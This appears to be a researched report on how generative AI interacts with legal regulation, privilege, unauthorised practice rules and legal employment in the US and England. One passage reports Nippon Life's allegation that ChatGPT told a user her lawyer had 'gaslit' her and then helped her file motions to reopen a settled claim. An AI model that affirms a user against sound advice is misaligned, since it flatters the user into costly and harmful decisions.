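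California bill SB 574 requires a lawyer responsible for a filing to personally verify every citation in it. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, quotes the law firm Holland & Knight's warning that this applies whether a citation came from AI, an associate or an old brief. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), legislators changed "the attorney" responsible to "an attorney" before the final vote. An associate on the case can therefore probably check the citations, but a paralegal can't do so in a lawyer's place.

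The statute also forbids lawyers to delegate "the practice of law" to generative AI, but does not define the phrase. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) warned that the ban could extend to research and drafting, because it prohibits delegation outright instead of requiring supervision. Holland & Knight reads the ban more narrowly and thinks AI may help with both if the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the statute's next paragraph sets conditions for using AI "to assist in the practice of law", which would make little sense if such help were already banned. The wording is stricter for arbitrators, who may not delegate any part of their decision-making to AI.

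### A client's chats with AI

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that neither rule covered a defendant's chats with Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) calls the case the first time a US federal judge considered AI and privilege.

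The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner argued that the documents contained information from his lawyers, that he had written them to consult his lawyers, and that he had later shared them with his lawyers.

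Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's chats with Claude. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from his lawyers, since they had not told him to use it, though Rakoff considered this a closer call. Work product protection failed because the lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

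According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), some uses of AI still don't forfeit privilege. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed Heppner to use it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that a business version with strict confidentiality terms might also lead to a different result. The wiki pairs the case with Warner v. Gilbarco, in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected AI-assisted material prepared by a plaintiff without a lawyer. Neither ruling binds other courts. The two are partly compatible, because a person without a lawyer does the preparation that a lawyer would otherwise do.

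Suppose the refrigerator maker's head of purchasing asks a public chatbot whether the company should have inspected the compressors sooner. After Heppner, the supplier could argue that it is entitled to read the chat. The same question put to in-house counsel would normally be privileged. A business therefore has a reason to ask a lawyer even when the chatbot's answer would be just as good.

### Who may advise, appear in court and own a firm

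American lawyers did not always have a monopoly on practising law. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, writes that an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter that right. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a document signed by a party's unlicensed agent, saying the licensing law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century companies began doing legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned companies from providing legal services.

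Every state prohibits the unauthorised practice of law, but the definitions vary and are often vague. Selling a blank lease with general instructions is usually lawful, while telling a particular tenant which clause to strike out usually requires a licence. A chatbot can move from general instructions to specific advice in the same conversation once the user describes the lease.

The right to speak in court is even narrower. People may represent themselves but generally can't have an unlicensed friend represent them, and a company can appear in federal court only through a lawyer. The refrigerator maker's chief executive could not argue the compressor case for the company, and neither could an AI model, even one that performed as well as Claude in Unikowsky's experiment.

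Nearly every state also bars non-lawyers from owning part of a law firm or sharing its fees. The ban is meant to stop investors from pushing lawyers to put profit ahead of clients, and the ABA's governing body reaffirmed its support for it in 2022. A software company can therefore sell AI to law firms but can't normally own one. It also can't easily hire lawyers to correct a chatbot's advice and sell the corrected version to the public.

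### Action against chatbots

DoNotPay advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2023 it planned to have AI feed lines to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after warnings from state bar officials. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, later alleged that the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. Under an order made final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. The order concerned advertising and does not stop other companies from offering AI legal help if they describe it honestly.

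A lawsuit against OpenAI raises the licensing question. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. Her lawyer told her the release she had signed ruled this out. According to the insurer, Nippon Life, she showed ChatGPT the lawyer's messages and asked whether she had been "gaslit". The chatbot's answer was yes. She fired the lawyer and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

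Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. The insurer is seeking $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's allegation that 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other papers in an earlier case were written with ChatGPT's help, and that a new lawsuit followed.

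In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argued that a system that predicts words can't have the knowledge and intent that the other claims require. Nippon replied that the relevant intent is that of OpenAI, which trained the system. Kalish points out that in the same filing OpenAI praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice, which is awkward for a company that denies providing legal advice. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

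Kalish thinks a human friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon's claim has weaknesses. The Illinois court of 1841 said the licensing law protects the person who relies on an unlicensed adviser, and in this case that person was Nippon's opponent, Dela Torre. Nippon also sued under the older Illinois statute, written for individuals, instead of the 1917 statute for companies, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. *Designed to Cross* treats the case as one about product design and argues that the line between legal information and legal practice depends on what a system is built to do, not on its accuracy or disclaimers. That is a more useful test for software than asking whether a chatbot is a lawyer, but courts have not adopted it.

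The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) proposes a broader rule, which would make companies liable for damage caused by a chatbot "impersonating" licensed professionals. The bill would apply even to chatbots that never claim to be human. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the bill covers any substantive advice that would be unauthorised practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for their losses, and a disclaimer would not protect the company. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends.

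The bill would make whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot liable, but not a developer that only licenses the technology. A tenants' charity that put a chatbot on its website could be liable for a wrong answer, while the maker of the underlying model would not be. The bill reached its third reading in the Senate in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability*. The last action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) is the bill's return to the Rules Committee on 5 June.

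### Arizona and Utah

Arizona is one of two states that have relaxed their rules enough to provide some evidence. It dropped its ban on outside ownership in 2021 and now licenses firms that non-lawyers own wholly or partly. By 2025 it had approved more than 100, including one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Many of them handle personal injury claims, where lawyers already worked for a share of the winnings and clients could get help. Outside money has gone mostly to profitable work, and there is little sign so far that it has made legal help with an ordinary lease or divorce much cheaper.

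Utah's Supreme Court went further in 2020 with a "sandbox", a trial scheme that let approved companies try new kinds of ownership and use non-lawyers or software to give legal help. Participants had to report regularly on their services and on complaints. The regulator reported fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand services. The court later tightened the conditions for entry, and the number of participants fell.

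The low complaint rate is encouraging, but it would not count advice that clients never discovered was wrong. A tenant who loses a deposit after missing a deadline may blame the landlord or the judge. There is also no good comparison with lawyers, because state bars usually count complaints per lawyer, not per piece of work. In a stronger test, independent lawyers would grade a random sample of advice from both groups without knowing who gave it.

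### What unqualified staff may do in England

In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice for money. The law reserves only a short list of activities for authorised people, including speaking in most courts and conducting litigation. A dispute over about £50,000 in unpaid legal fees tested the restriction on conducting litigation. The firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm to recover the money from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. The hired firm's head of commercial litigation signed the claim but had no practising certificate (Skelton, 2026, *A sigh of relief*).

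In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Breaking this rule is a crime. After the ruling, many firms reduced the work that paralegals and other non-solicitors did, according to New Law Journal's *Mazur appeal begins* (2026).

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. According to the court's summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), an unauthorised person may do any of the tasks in a lawsuit on behalf of an authorised lawyer who supervises properly and remains responsible for them. For some work the lawyer may have to approve each step in advance, while for routine work regular meetings and checks on a sample may be enough. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) warns that both people commit an offence if the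 supervision is inadequate. The parties also largely agreed that several common tasks, including gathering evidence and writing to the other side, probably fall outside the reserved category.

AI can save much more labour if lawyers may check a sample of its work instead of all of it. Suppose a firm issues 1,000 routine debt claims a month and a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each. Checking them all takes about 167 hours, a full-time job, while checking 5% takes a little over eight hours. California's rule on citations does not allow sampling for that part of a filing.

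The Court of Appeal's ruling was about people, so applying it to AI is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the ruling depends on who takes responsibility. But a model may be harder to supervise than a paralegal, just as its drafts are harder for a judge to question than a law clerk's. Akber Datoo, in the Law Society Gazette, compares the lawyer to a fuse, which doesn't direct the current and exists to fail when the system is under strain. A lawyer who signs for thousands of claims after reading a few dozen is in a similar position.

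The judgment also affects people without a lawyer, who may conduct their own cases but have no right to delegate that work to an unauthorised third party. A chatbot that drafts a claim for its user to file is probably permitted. An agent that issues and serves the claim by itself might not be, if a court decided that the company behind it had taken responsibility for those steps.

### Garfield.Law

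In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law, the first firm it had authorised to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A client uploads invoices and contracts, and the system drafts letters and court forms and guides the client through the small claims process. The firm acts only for claimants and charges £2 per letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025).

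The SRA checked how the firm would control quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, which removes the risk of invented cases. This restriction works for small debts because most of these cases depend on invoices and emails, but it would not work for the compressor case. The client must approve every step, named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

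Garfield's co-founder Philip Young first read the documents in every live claim and planned to check only a sample chosen by risk later, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the sampling works, one solicitor could oversee far more claims than a conventional firm with the same staff could handle.

Garfield reported its first court win in June 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) describes a freelancer who used Garfield to prepare and issue a claim for unpaid fees and won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court. The service cost about £400, and a human handled the advocacy, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First*. Small claims courts rarely make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so a solicitor charging £250 an hour would have used up the award in 28 hours, or a £1,000 debt in four. Much of what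 Garfield does is therefore probably work that no lawyer would have done.

One win is not enough to tell how often Garfield's claims fail, or whether some debtors pay money they don't owe because they can't afford to respond. The SRA seems satisfied enough to continue, and in February 2026 it authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa and citizenship questions. A wrong answer could lead to someone losing the right to stay in the country, so this work is a harder test than debt collection. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reports that no other country has taken the same approach.

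### Whom the rules protect

Defenders of strict rules argue that clients can't judge the advice they receive. In Dela Torre's case, if Nippon's account is accurate, the client disliked the lawyer's apparently correct advice and welcomed the chatbot's wrong advice. The federal data on people without a lawyer also fit this argument, since judges dismissed complaints that looked AI-written more often than others, though people who used AI may simply have had weaker cases. Licensing at least gives clients a trained adviser whom a regulator can discipline.

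Critics reply that most people can't choose between a chatbot and a good lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The ban on unlicensed advice applies even when the advice is free. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted trained volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a one-page form answering debt collection suits. A trial judge allowed it in 2022 on free speech grounds, but a federal appeals court set that order aside in September 2025 and required a legal test more favourable to the state.

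There is also evidence that lawyers have used the rules against competitors. In a 1981 study of how the bans were enforced, the law scholar Deborah Rhode found that only about 2% of matters involved a customer who complained of a specific injury. An Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay for unauthorised practice in 2023, and the judge dismissed the case because the firm could not show that it had been harmed. Rhode's figure is old and, like Utah's complaint rate, misses people who don't recognise bad advice and so don't report it. But if unlicensed advice often did serious damage, the authorities should have found more injured customers.

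The case for licensing is strongest in court, where one missed deadline can end a claim and bad work also harms the other side and burdens the judge. It is much weaker for routine advice. England has long let unlicensed people sell legal advice, and its regulator has also authorised AI firms under supervision. American rules do little to stop people from asking a general chatbot about a lease or a debt, as many already do, but they make it harder for a company to combine the chatbot with lawyers who check its work. Garfield's clients can complain about a named solicitor and the firm is insured, while someone who asks ChatGPT about an unpaid invoice has neither protection.

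## Jobs, hiring and pay in law since 2022

Licensing rules let law firms use AI for most of their research and drafting, and many now do. Yet American law firms and other legal businesses employed more people in October 2026 than ever before. Meanwhile, large firms hired fewer new graduates, British employers advertised far fewer paralegal jobs, and a few firms named AI as a reason for cutting staff. These trends can coexist because faster work can raise or lower the demand for lawyers' time.

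### Hours, prices and demand

Suppose AI cuts the hours that a typical matter takes by a share s, and a share p of that saving reaches the client as a lower price. Demand has an elasticity of e, which means roughly that a 1% fall in price brings in e% more matters. Total hours then change by this factor:

(1 − s) × (1 − ps)^(−e)

The first part is the fall in hours per matter. The second is the rise in the number of matters, now that the price is (1 − ps) times what it was. A saving of 30% (s = 0.3) is within the range that randomised trials found for single tasks. Lawyers who used to work 1,000 hours in total would then work the following:

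| | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the saving reaches the price (p = 0) | 700 hours | 700 hours |
| All of the saving reaches the price (p = 1) | 837 hours | 1,000 hours |

If the price stays the same, clients have no reason to bring more work, so hours fall by the full 30% whatever the elasticity (e). If the price falls by 30%, clients bring 20% more matters when e is 0.5 and 43% more when e is 1. The 43% increase exactly replaces the lost hours, so hours grow only if e is above 1. If only half of the saving reaches the price, e has to be about 2.2 to keep hours level, so job losses are more likely when firms keep most of the saving.

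Elasticity varies widely between clients. The compressor supplier has to answer the lawsuit whatever its lawyers charge, so its e is close to zero. A shop owner who now copies leases from the internet might buy several a year if they were cheap. Even among clients who respond to price, a price cut doesn't always raise demand as the formula predicts, because someone with $2,000 can't afford a divorce at $10,000 or at $7,000.

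Most lawyers would also save less than 30% of their whole working week, since they spend much of it on tasks that AI barely speeds up. In the earlier example, briefs and summaries took up 45% of the week, so saving 30% of that time reduces the hours needed for the same work by 13.5%. If e is 0.5 and the whole saving is passed on, total hours would fall by 7%. Economic growth could make up for that in a few years.

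### Who keeps the saving

How a firm bills largely determines how much of the saving from AI reaches the client. At $500 an hour, a ten-hour memo costs $5,000. If AI cuts the work to seven hours and the rate stays the same, the client pays $3,500 and gets the whole saving. If the firm raises its rate to $600, the client pays $4,200 and gets just over half. With a fixed fee of $5,000, the firm keeps the whole saving until the client negotiates a new fee. If AI leads firms to replace hourly billing with fixed fees, as commentators often expect, clients could at first get less of the saving and associates could have fewer hours.

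According to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026), 70% of in-house lawyers expect AI to make their outside firms more productive, but only 6% think most of their firms deliver this so far. Some of the other 94% may be unable to tell, since an invoice shows the hours billed but not the hours the work would have taken without AI.

Large clients can also take work away from law firms by doing it in-house. In January 2026 the telecoms company AT&T set up an in-house unit of about 38 people that does legal work primarily with AI. LawFuel reports that the unit has taken over thousands of hours of work from law firms, and that AT&T plans to cut its list of national firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20. This is a real threat to firms, but the hours are still few. If an associate bills 1,800 hours a year, even several thousand hours amount to only a few jobs. The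 shorter list may also just mean more work for each remaining firm.

In official statistics, an in-house lawyer at AT&T counts as a telecoms employee, so a job that moves from a law firm to a client drops out of the legal industry's job count even though the lawyer is still doing legal work.

### Cases with an opponent

The formula treats each matter as a fixed amount of work that AI completes faster. The researchers Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that opposing sides may spend the time they save on more work. A brief has to be better than the other side's, so there is no fixed standard at which it is good enough. If the refrigerator maker's lawyers can write a motion in half the time, they may write two, and the supplier's lawyers have to answer both. Each side then works as long as before, and neither gains an advantage.

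With this effect, hours per matter change by (1 − s) × (1 + g), where g is the growth in the amount of work on each matter. A 30% saving disappears if g reaches 43%. Shah and Levy found that federal cases with lawyers on both sides now produce 23% more docket entries. If work per matter rose in proportion, the net saving would be 14% instead of 30%. This is a loose comparison, because docket entries range from one-line notices to long briefs, and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase.

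Such an arms race would protect lawyers' jobs and do little for their clients, but it has limits. A sensible company would not spend $4 million to defend a $3 million claim, and rising costs push both sides to settle. Judges can restrict the length of briefs, and the federal rules normally allow each side only ten depositions. The supplier's lawyers can also use AI to read and answer the second motion, so g would have to keep growing to preserve their hours. Much legal work, such as writing a will or advising a company on its tax filings, also has no opponent.

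The argument is therefore most convincing for lawsuits in which the sum at stake is much larger than the legal fees. Unlike a landlord chasing $3,000 in rent, a company facing a $2 billion patent claim will probably pay for every extra hour of work that might help.

### A record number of jobs

American legal services had 1,251,200 jobs in October 2026, seasonally adjusted (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), which Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* calls a record. The July total was 1,245,200, up 1.8% from a year earlier. TaxProf Blog's *Law Jobs* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the May figure was 7.6% higher than five years earlier.

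Legal services also grew faster than several other industries whose employees work mainly with text, figures or code.

| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| Accounting, tax preparation and payroll | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
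| Publishing | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| All jobs outside farming | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +0.6% |

These numbers rule out a large net loss of legal jobs so far, but AI may still have saved labour. For example, legal jobs could grow by 2% a year while AI reduced hours per matter by 3% a year, if clients brought about 5% more matters each year. Recruiters quoted in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026) described strong demand in finance, real estate and mergers, which would have increased the number of matters.

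The total also combines everyone who works for a legal business, from partners on the payroll to receptionists. The Bureau's monthly figures have no breakdown by occupation. If paralegals and secretaries hold 250,000 of these jobs (a guess for illustration), a 5% fall in the past year would have eliminated 12,500 of them. Growth of 3.5% in all other jobs would have masked that loss in the total.

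Judges, law clerks and prosecutors are missing because they work for governments. In-house lawyers and most lawyers who practise alone are also missing. A separate annual series from the Bureau, FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026), includes self-employed people with unincorporated businesses, but it runs only to 2025 and does not separate lawyers from support staff either.

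The Bureau's occupational estimates count lawyers and paralegals separately, though with a longer delay. They show about 865,000 lawyers and 376,000 paralegals across all employers in 2024. The number of legal secretaries had been falling for years before ChatGPT, as lawyers began typing their own letters, so a further fall since 2022 would not by itself be evidence that language models caused it.

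Pay has also diverged. Between May 2022 and May 2024, lawyers' median annual pay rose 11%, from $135,740 to $151,160, according to the Bureau. Paralegals' median pay rose 3%, from $59,200 to $61,010. Consumer prices rose by about 7%, so after inflation, median pay increased for lawyers but fell for paralegals.

Software that replaced paralegals and made lawyers more productive would produce this pattern, but the timing is a poor match, because Thomson Reuters' surveys suggest that few law firms had adopted generative AI by early 2024. Median pay can also increase without anyone getting a rise if firms hire fewer beginners, because the typical employee is then more experienced and better paid.

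Many large firms raised the starting salary for associates from $215,000 to $225,000 in late 2023. They were still competing for graduates a year after ChatGPT came out, although a firm can raise starting pay while hiring fewer graduates.

### New graduates at large firms

If AI is displacing anyone in law firms, it is most likely beginners. The most quoted evidence comes from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which tracks the first jobs of American law graduates. Mehta (2026), in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*, reports that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the Class of 2025, about 540 (7.5%) fewer than the year before. This was the first drop at firms of that size since the Class of 2014.

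But there were also 7.0% fewer graduates to hire, so a graduate's chance of a job at a large firm hardly changed. About 18.3% of the Class of 2024 went to a firm of that size, compared with 18.2% of the Class of 2025. Of the graduates whose employment status NALP knew, 92.8% had work by March 2026, the second-highest rate on record, and a record 84.6% had jobs that required or anticipated a law licence.

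Smaller firms cut back less than the largest ones. Excluding the largest firms, NALP's total for private practice fell by roughly 3%, less than half the percentage fall in the number of graduates. Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires* notes that federal hiring dropped significantly, which may have sent some graduates to small firms instead. Another possible reason is that large firms wanted fewer beginners.

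Even if they did, the timing makes AI an unlikely main cause. Large firms hire most new associates from their summer programmes, and they recruit students for those programmes about two years before graduation. They made most of their decisions about the Class of 2025 in 2023, when the best available model was GPT-4 and high interest rates had slowed the market for mergers. Summer programmes in 2026 and 2027 will be much better evidence of what firms expect from AI agents. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) points to shrinking summer classes as a sign of more pressure to come. "Cutting" is too strong a word for the present figures, which show 540 fewer new hires rather than dismissals.

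Firms may also prefer to hire experienced lawyers. In a survey of 141 American and Canadian firms by NALP's research foundation, 3,296 experienced associates joined from other employers in 2025, compared with 3,039 entry-level associates. A firm that expects AI to write first drafts has a reason to want associates who can spot the errors. But firms also want experienced people when they have a sudden rush of deals, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which explains the hiring.

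### Paralegal vacancies in Britain

GenieAI, a company that sells legal AI, counted job advertisements on three British websites. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal listings on one of them, Adzuna, had fallen by 61% since August 2023. Over the past year, paralegal listings fell by about 21% on all three sites and listings for legal secretaries fell by 37%, while British vacancies overall fell by 7.1%. The number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose by 3.1% in the year to April 2026, reaching a record 176,440.

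GenieAI concluded that AI was displacing entry-level workers, but it did not test this. It had no information on which employers used AI, so it based the conclusion on paralegals doing tasks that AI can now do. GenieAI also benefits if law firms believe that their competitors are replacing paralegals with software.

If paralegal listings on Adzuna fell by the 21% average in the last year, they had already halved by the middle of 2025, before AI agents that could complete a whole assignment were in common use. GenieAI compared paralegals with the wider job market only over the last year, so there is no benchmark for the 61% fall since August 2023. Some of that fall reflects cutbacks by employers across Britain after a hiring boom.

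The High Court's Mazur ruling, which barred unqualified staff from conducting litigation, may also explain the last year of GenieAI's data. The ruling stood from September 2025 to the end of March 2026, so English firms had a legal reason to hire solicitors instead of paralegals for about half of that year. The government had also raised employers' payroll taxes in April 2025, which affected low-paid jobs more.

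Job advertisements can fall even when the number of jobs does not. If paralegals become nervous about the market and stop changing employers, firms need fewer advertisements to keep the same number of staff. The record number of solicitors, by contrast, counts people already in the profession, and it would keep rising for a while even if firms hired fewer newcomers. The British figures justify watching paralegal jobs closely, but they are far from proof that AI has removed 61% of them.

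### Layoffs and the reasons firms give

A few firms have said that AI contributed to job cuts. In November 2025 Clifford Chance planned to cut about 50 business services jobs in London, a tenth of that group, and gave greater use of AI as one reason. Baker McKenzie also mentioned AI when it announced cuts to business staff in February 2026, which press reports put at between 600 and 1,000 jobs worldwide.

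These employees work in departments such as marketing, finance and human resources, and most do not give legal advice or draft contracts. Their jobs resemble office work in other industries, which is also highly exposed to AI. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of how AI affects jobs for associates or paralegals. Clifford Chance was also moving work to cheaper offices abroad, so some London staff would have lost their jobs even without AI.

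Frank and colleagues describe what critics call "AI washing", in which managers blame AI for cuts they are making to save money or reverse earlier overhiring. Law firms have an obvious motive to do this, since investing in AI sounds better to clients than having hired too many people. But public statements could also miss most of the displacement, because a firm that quietly stops replacing its document reviewers has no reason to announce it.

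No one has shown that AI played a part in the largest recent layoff in American law. Li (2026), in *Weil Gotshal gives notice of intent to lay off nearly 1K employees*, reports that the New York firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges gave notice for 888 employees in New York and that the cuts affect another 107 in California. The firm had announced in late October that it would dissolve, after a series of partners left and merger talks with Willkie Farr & Gallagher failed. Federal law requires employers of this size to give at least 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or closure.

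Hundreds of Weil's lawyers have already found jobs, some at former rivals such as Kirkland & Ellis and Simpson Thacher. They are taking their work with them, because a client in the middle of a merger still needs lawyers when its firm collapses. Support staff may find it harder to move to the new firms. The 995 New York layoffs are due by 4 February 2027. That is about 40% of the 2,400 jobs that legal services gained in October, so the collapse could show up in the industry's monthly figures.

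Mergers also lead to job cuts, because a merged firm rarely needs two payroll departments. Mehta mentions reductions at McDermott Will & Schulte and at A&O Shearman, both formed by recent mergers, and recruiters and commentators attribute these cuts to reorganisation. If a merged firm also buys an AI tool that year, outsiders cannot tell how many of the jobs it would have cut without the tool.

### Hiring that weakened before ChatGPT

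One way to measure the effect of AI on jobs is to compare them before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues tested whether that date marks a real turning point, using monthly US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each broad occupational group in each state, they divided the number of people claiming benefits by the number employed to approximate the risk of being unemployed.

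That risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations than in barely exposed ones such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Legal occupations were among those whose risk rose early. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off. If AI were the cause, one would expect it to have risen.

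Interest rates fit the timing better. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so companies make fewer acquisitions and build less, and law firms have fewer deals to staff. Exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT's release when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their calculation. Once they allowed rates to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently, the release explained almost nothing more.

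More than ten million LinkedIn profiles show a similar pattern. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to start in jobs exposed to AI, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. The profiles are a useful addition to the unemployment benefit records, which would miss young people who have never had a job because they usually can't claim.

The study is strong evidence against blaming ChatGPT for everything that has gone wrong since 2022, but it does not rule out a smaller effect in law. The unemployment records put lawyers, paralegals and court reporters in one group, so gains for lawyers could hide losses for paralegals. The whole country also had the same interest rate and got the same AI models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate completely with any statistical method. The records end in October 2025, before most of the AI agents that law firms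 are now trying came out.

A Danish study that Frank and colleagues cite found almost universal use of chatbots in workplaces that supported them, but no measurable effect on earnings. Anthropic's March 2026 study found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed jobs, but it did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

Researchers could learn more by comparing law firms that adopted the same AI tool at different times. If junior hiring fell at each firm soon after it adopted the tool, but not at similar firms that had not yet adopted it, interest rates could not explain the difference, because all the firms face the same rates. Firms have the necessary records of hours, staff and software but rarely let outsiders see them.

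Total American employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers faced elevated interest rates and inflation. If law firms hire less in 2027, the weaker job market may make it harder to tell how much of the decline is due to improving AI tools.

### Training associates without the routine work

Junior associates have traditionally learned by doing dull work. Someone who has read 200 supply contracts knows what an ordinary liability cap looks like and will notice an unusual one. If AI reads the contracts, the client gets the review sooner, but the associate may never learn to spot unusual terms.

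Some firms have responded by giving junior lawyers paid time to learn AI. At Ropes & Gray, first-year associates can meet about 20% of their annual hours target with AI training and experiments, which the firm does not bill to clients. LawFuel puts this at roughly 400 hours for a target of 1,900. At $500 an hour, 20% of that target would be worth up to $190,000 in billings per associate, if the firm could have sold the time. The firm has extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. It also ran a competition in which 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built AI tools for real work.

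An associate can become very good at building an AI tool that extracts liability caps from contracts and still not know which cap a client should refuse. In Google's trial with patent lawyers, senior lawyers' own skills improved after 90 days with an AI tool, but juniors' did not on average, which suggests that the danger is real.

A firm could instead have juniors still do some of the old work themselves. An associate might review 20 of the 200 contracts unaided, compare the results with the AI's, and discuss the differences with a partner. This keeps the most instructive part of the job and most of the time saving. It only works if somebody pays for the associate's review and the partner's time, and clients who already object to paying for beginners' training will object more when they know software could have done the review.

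Competition between firms makes the problem worse. A firm that spends heavily on training a first-year associate may lose that person in the third year to a rival that paid nothing for the training. Each firm would do better by hiring experienced associates and leaving the training to others, but if they all did so, there would soon be few experienced associates to hire. Experienced hires outnumbered beginners in the NALP survey, which shows that firms already rely heavily on each other's training.

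Law firms could hire fewer beginners and still have enough partners. Suppose a firm hires 40 associates a year and four of them eventually become partners. If it hires only 30, it can still appoint four by promoting 13% instead of 10%. The quality of the associates' experience is a bigger worry than their number, because a smaller group that has mostly supervised software may include fewer people whom clients would trust with a difficult case.

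### Legal engineers and the forecast to 2034

New technology also creates jobs, and the one law firms talk about most is the legal engineer. Legal engineers turn lawyers' working methods into instructions and tools that an AI system can use. In *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026), Jana Elmore describes them as "the translators between the legal tech and the legal profession". Elmore left a large firm after ten years as a litigator to join the legal AI company Legora. The job title has no settled definition, and law firms often prefer titles that include the word "innovation".

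Very few AI-related jobs have appeared in law so far, and even several hundred would be a small number beside 1.25 million legal jobs. In the first half of 2026, 46 lawyers left the 200 highest-earning American law firms for AI companies, and 15 of them became legal engineers, according to Krajelis. Law firms are also hiring. Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts in its new AI subsidiary in September 2026, and LawFuel lists Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Cravath and Covington & Burling among the other firms looking for such people.

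These jobs also suit different people from those most at risk. Elmore had a decade of experience, and Krajelis reports that employers want the rare candidates who know both law and engineering. A paralegal who has lost filing and drafting work is unlikely to get one of these jobs. As with Bessen's typesetters and graphic designers, the total number of jobs might not fall, but the new jobs could go to different people from those who lost work.

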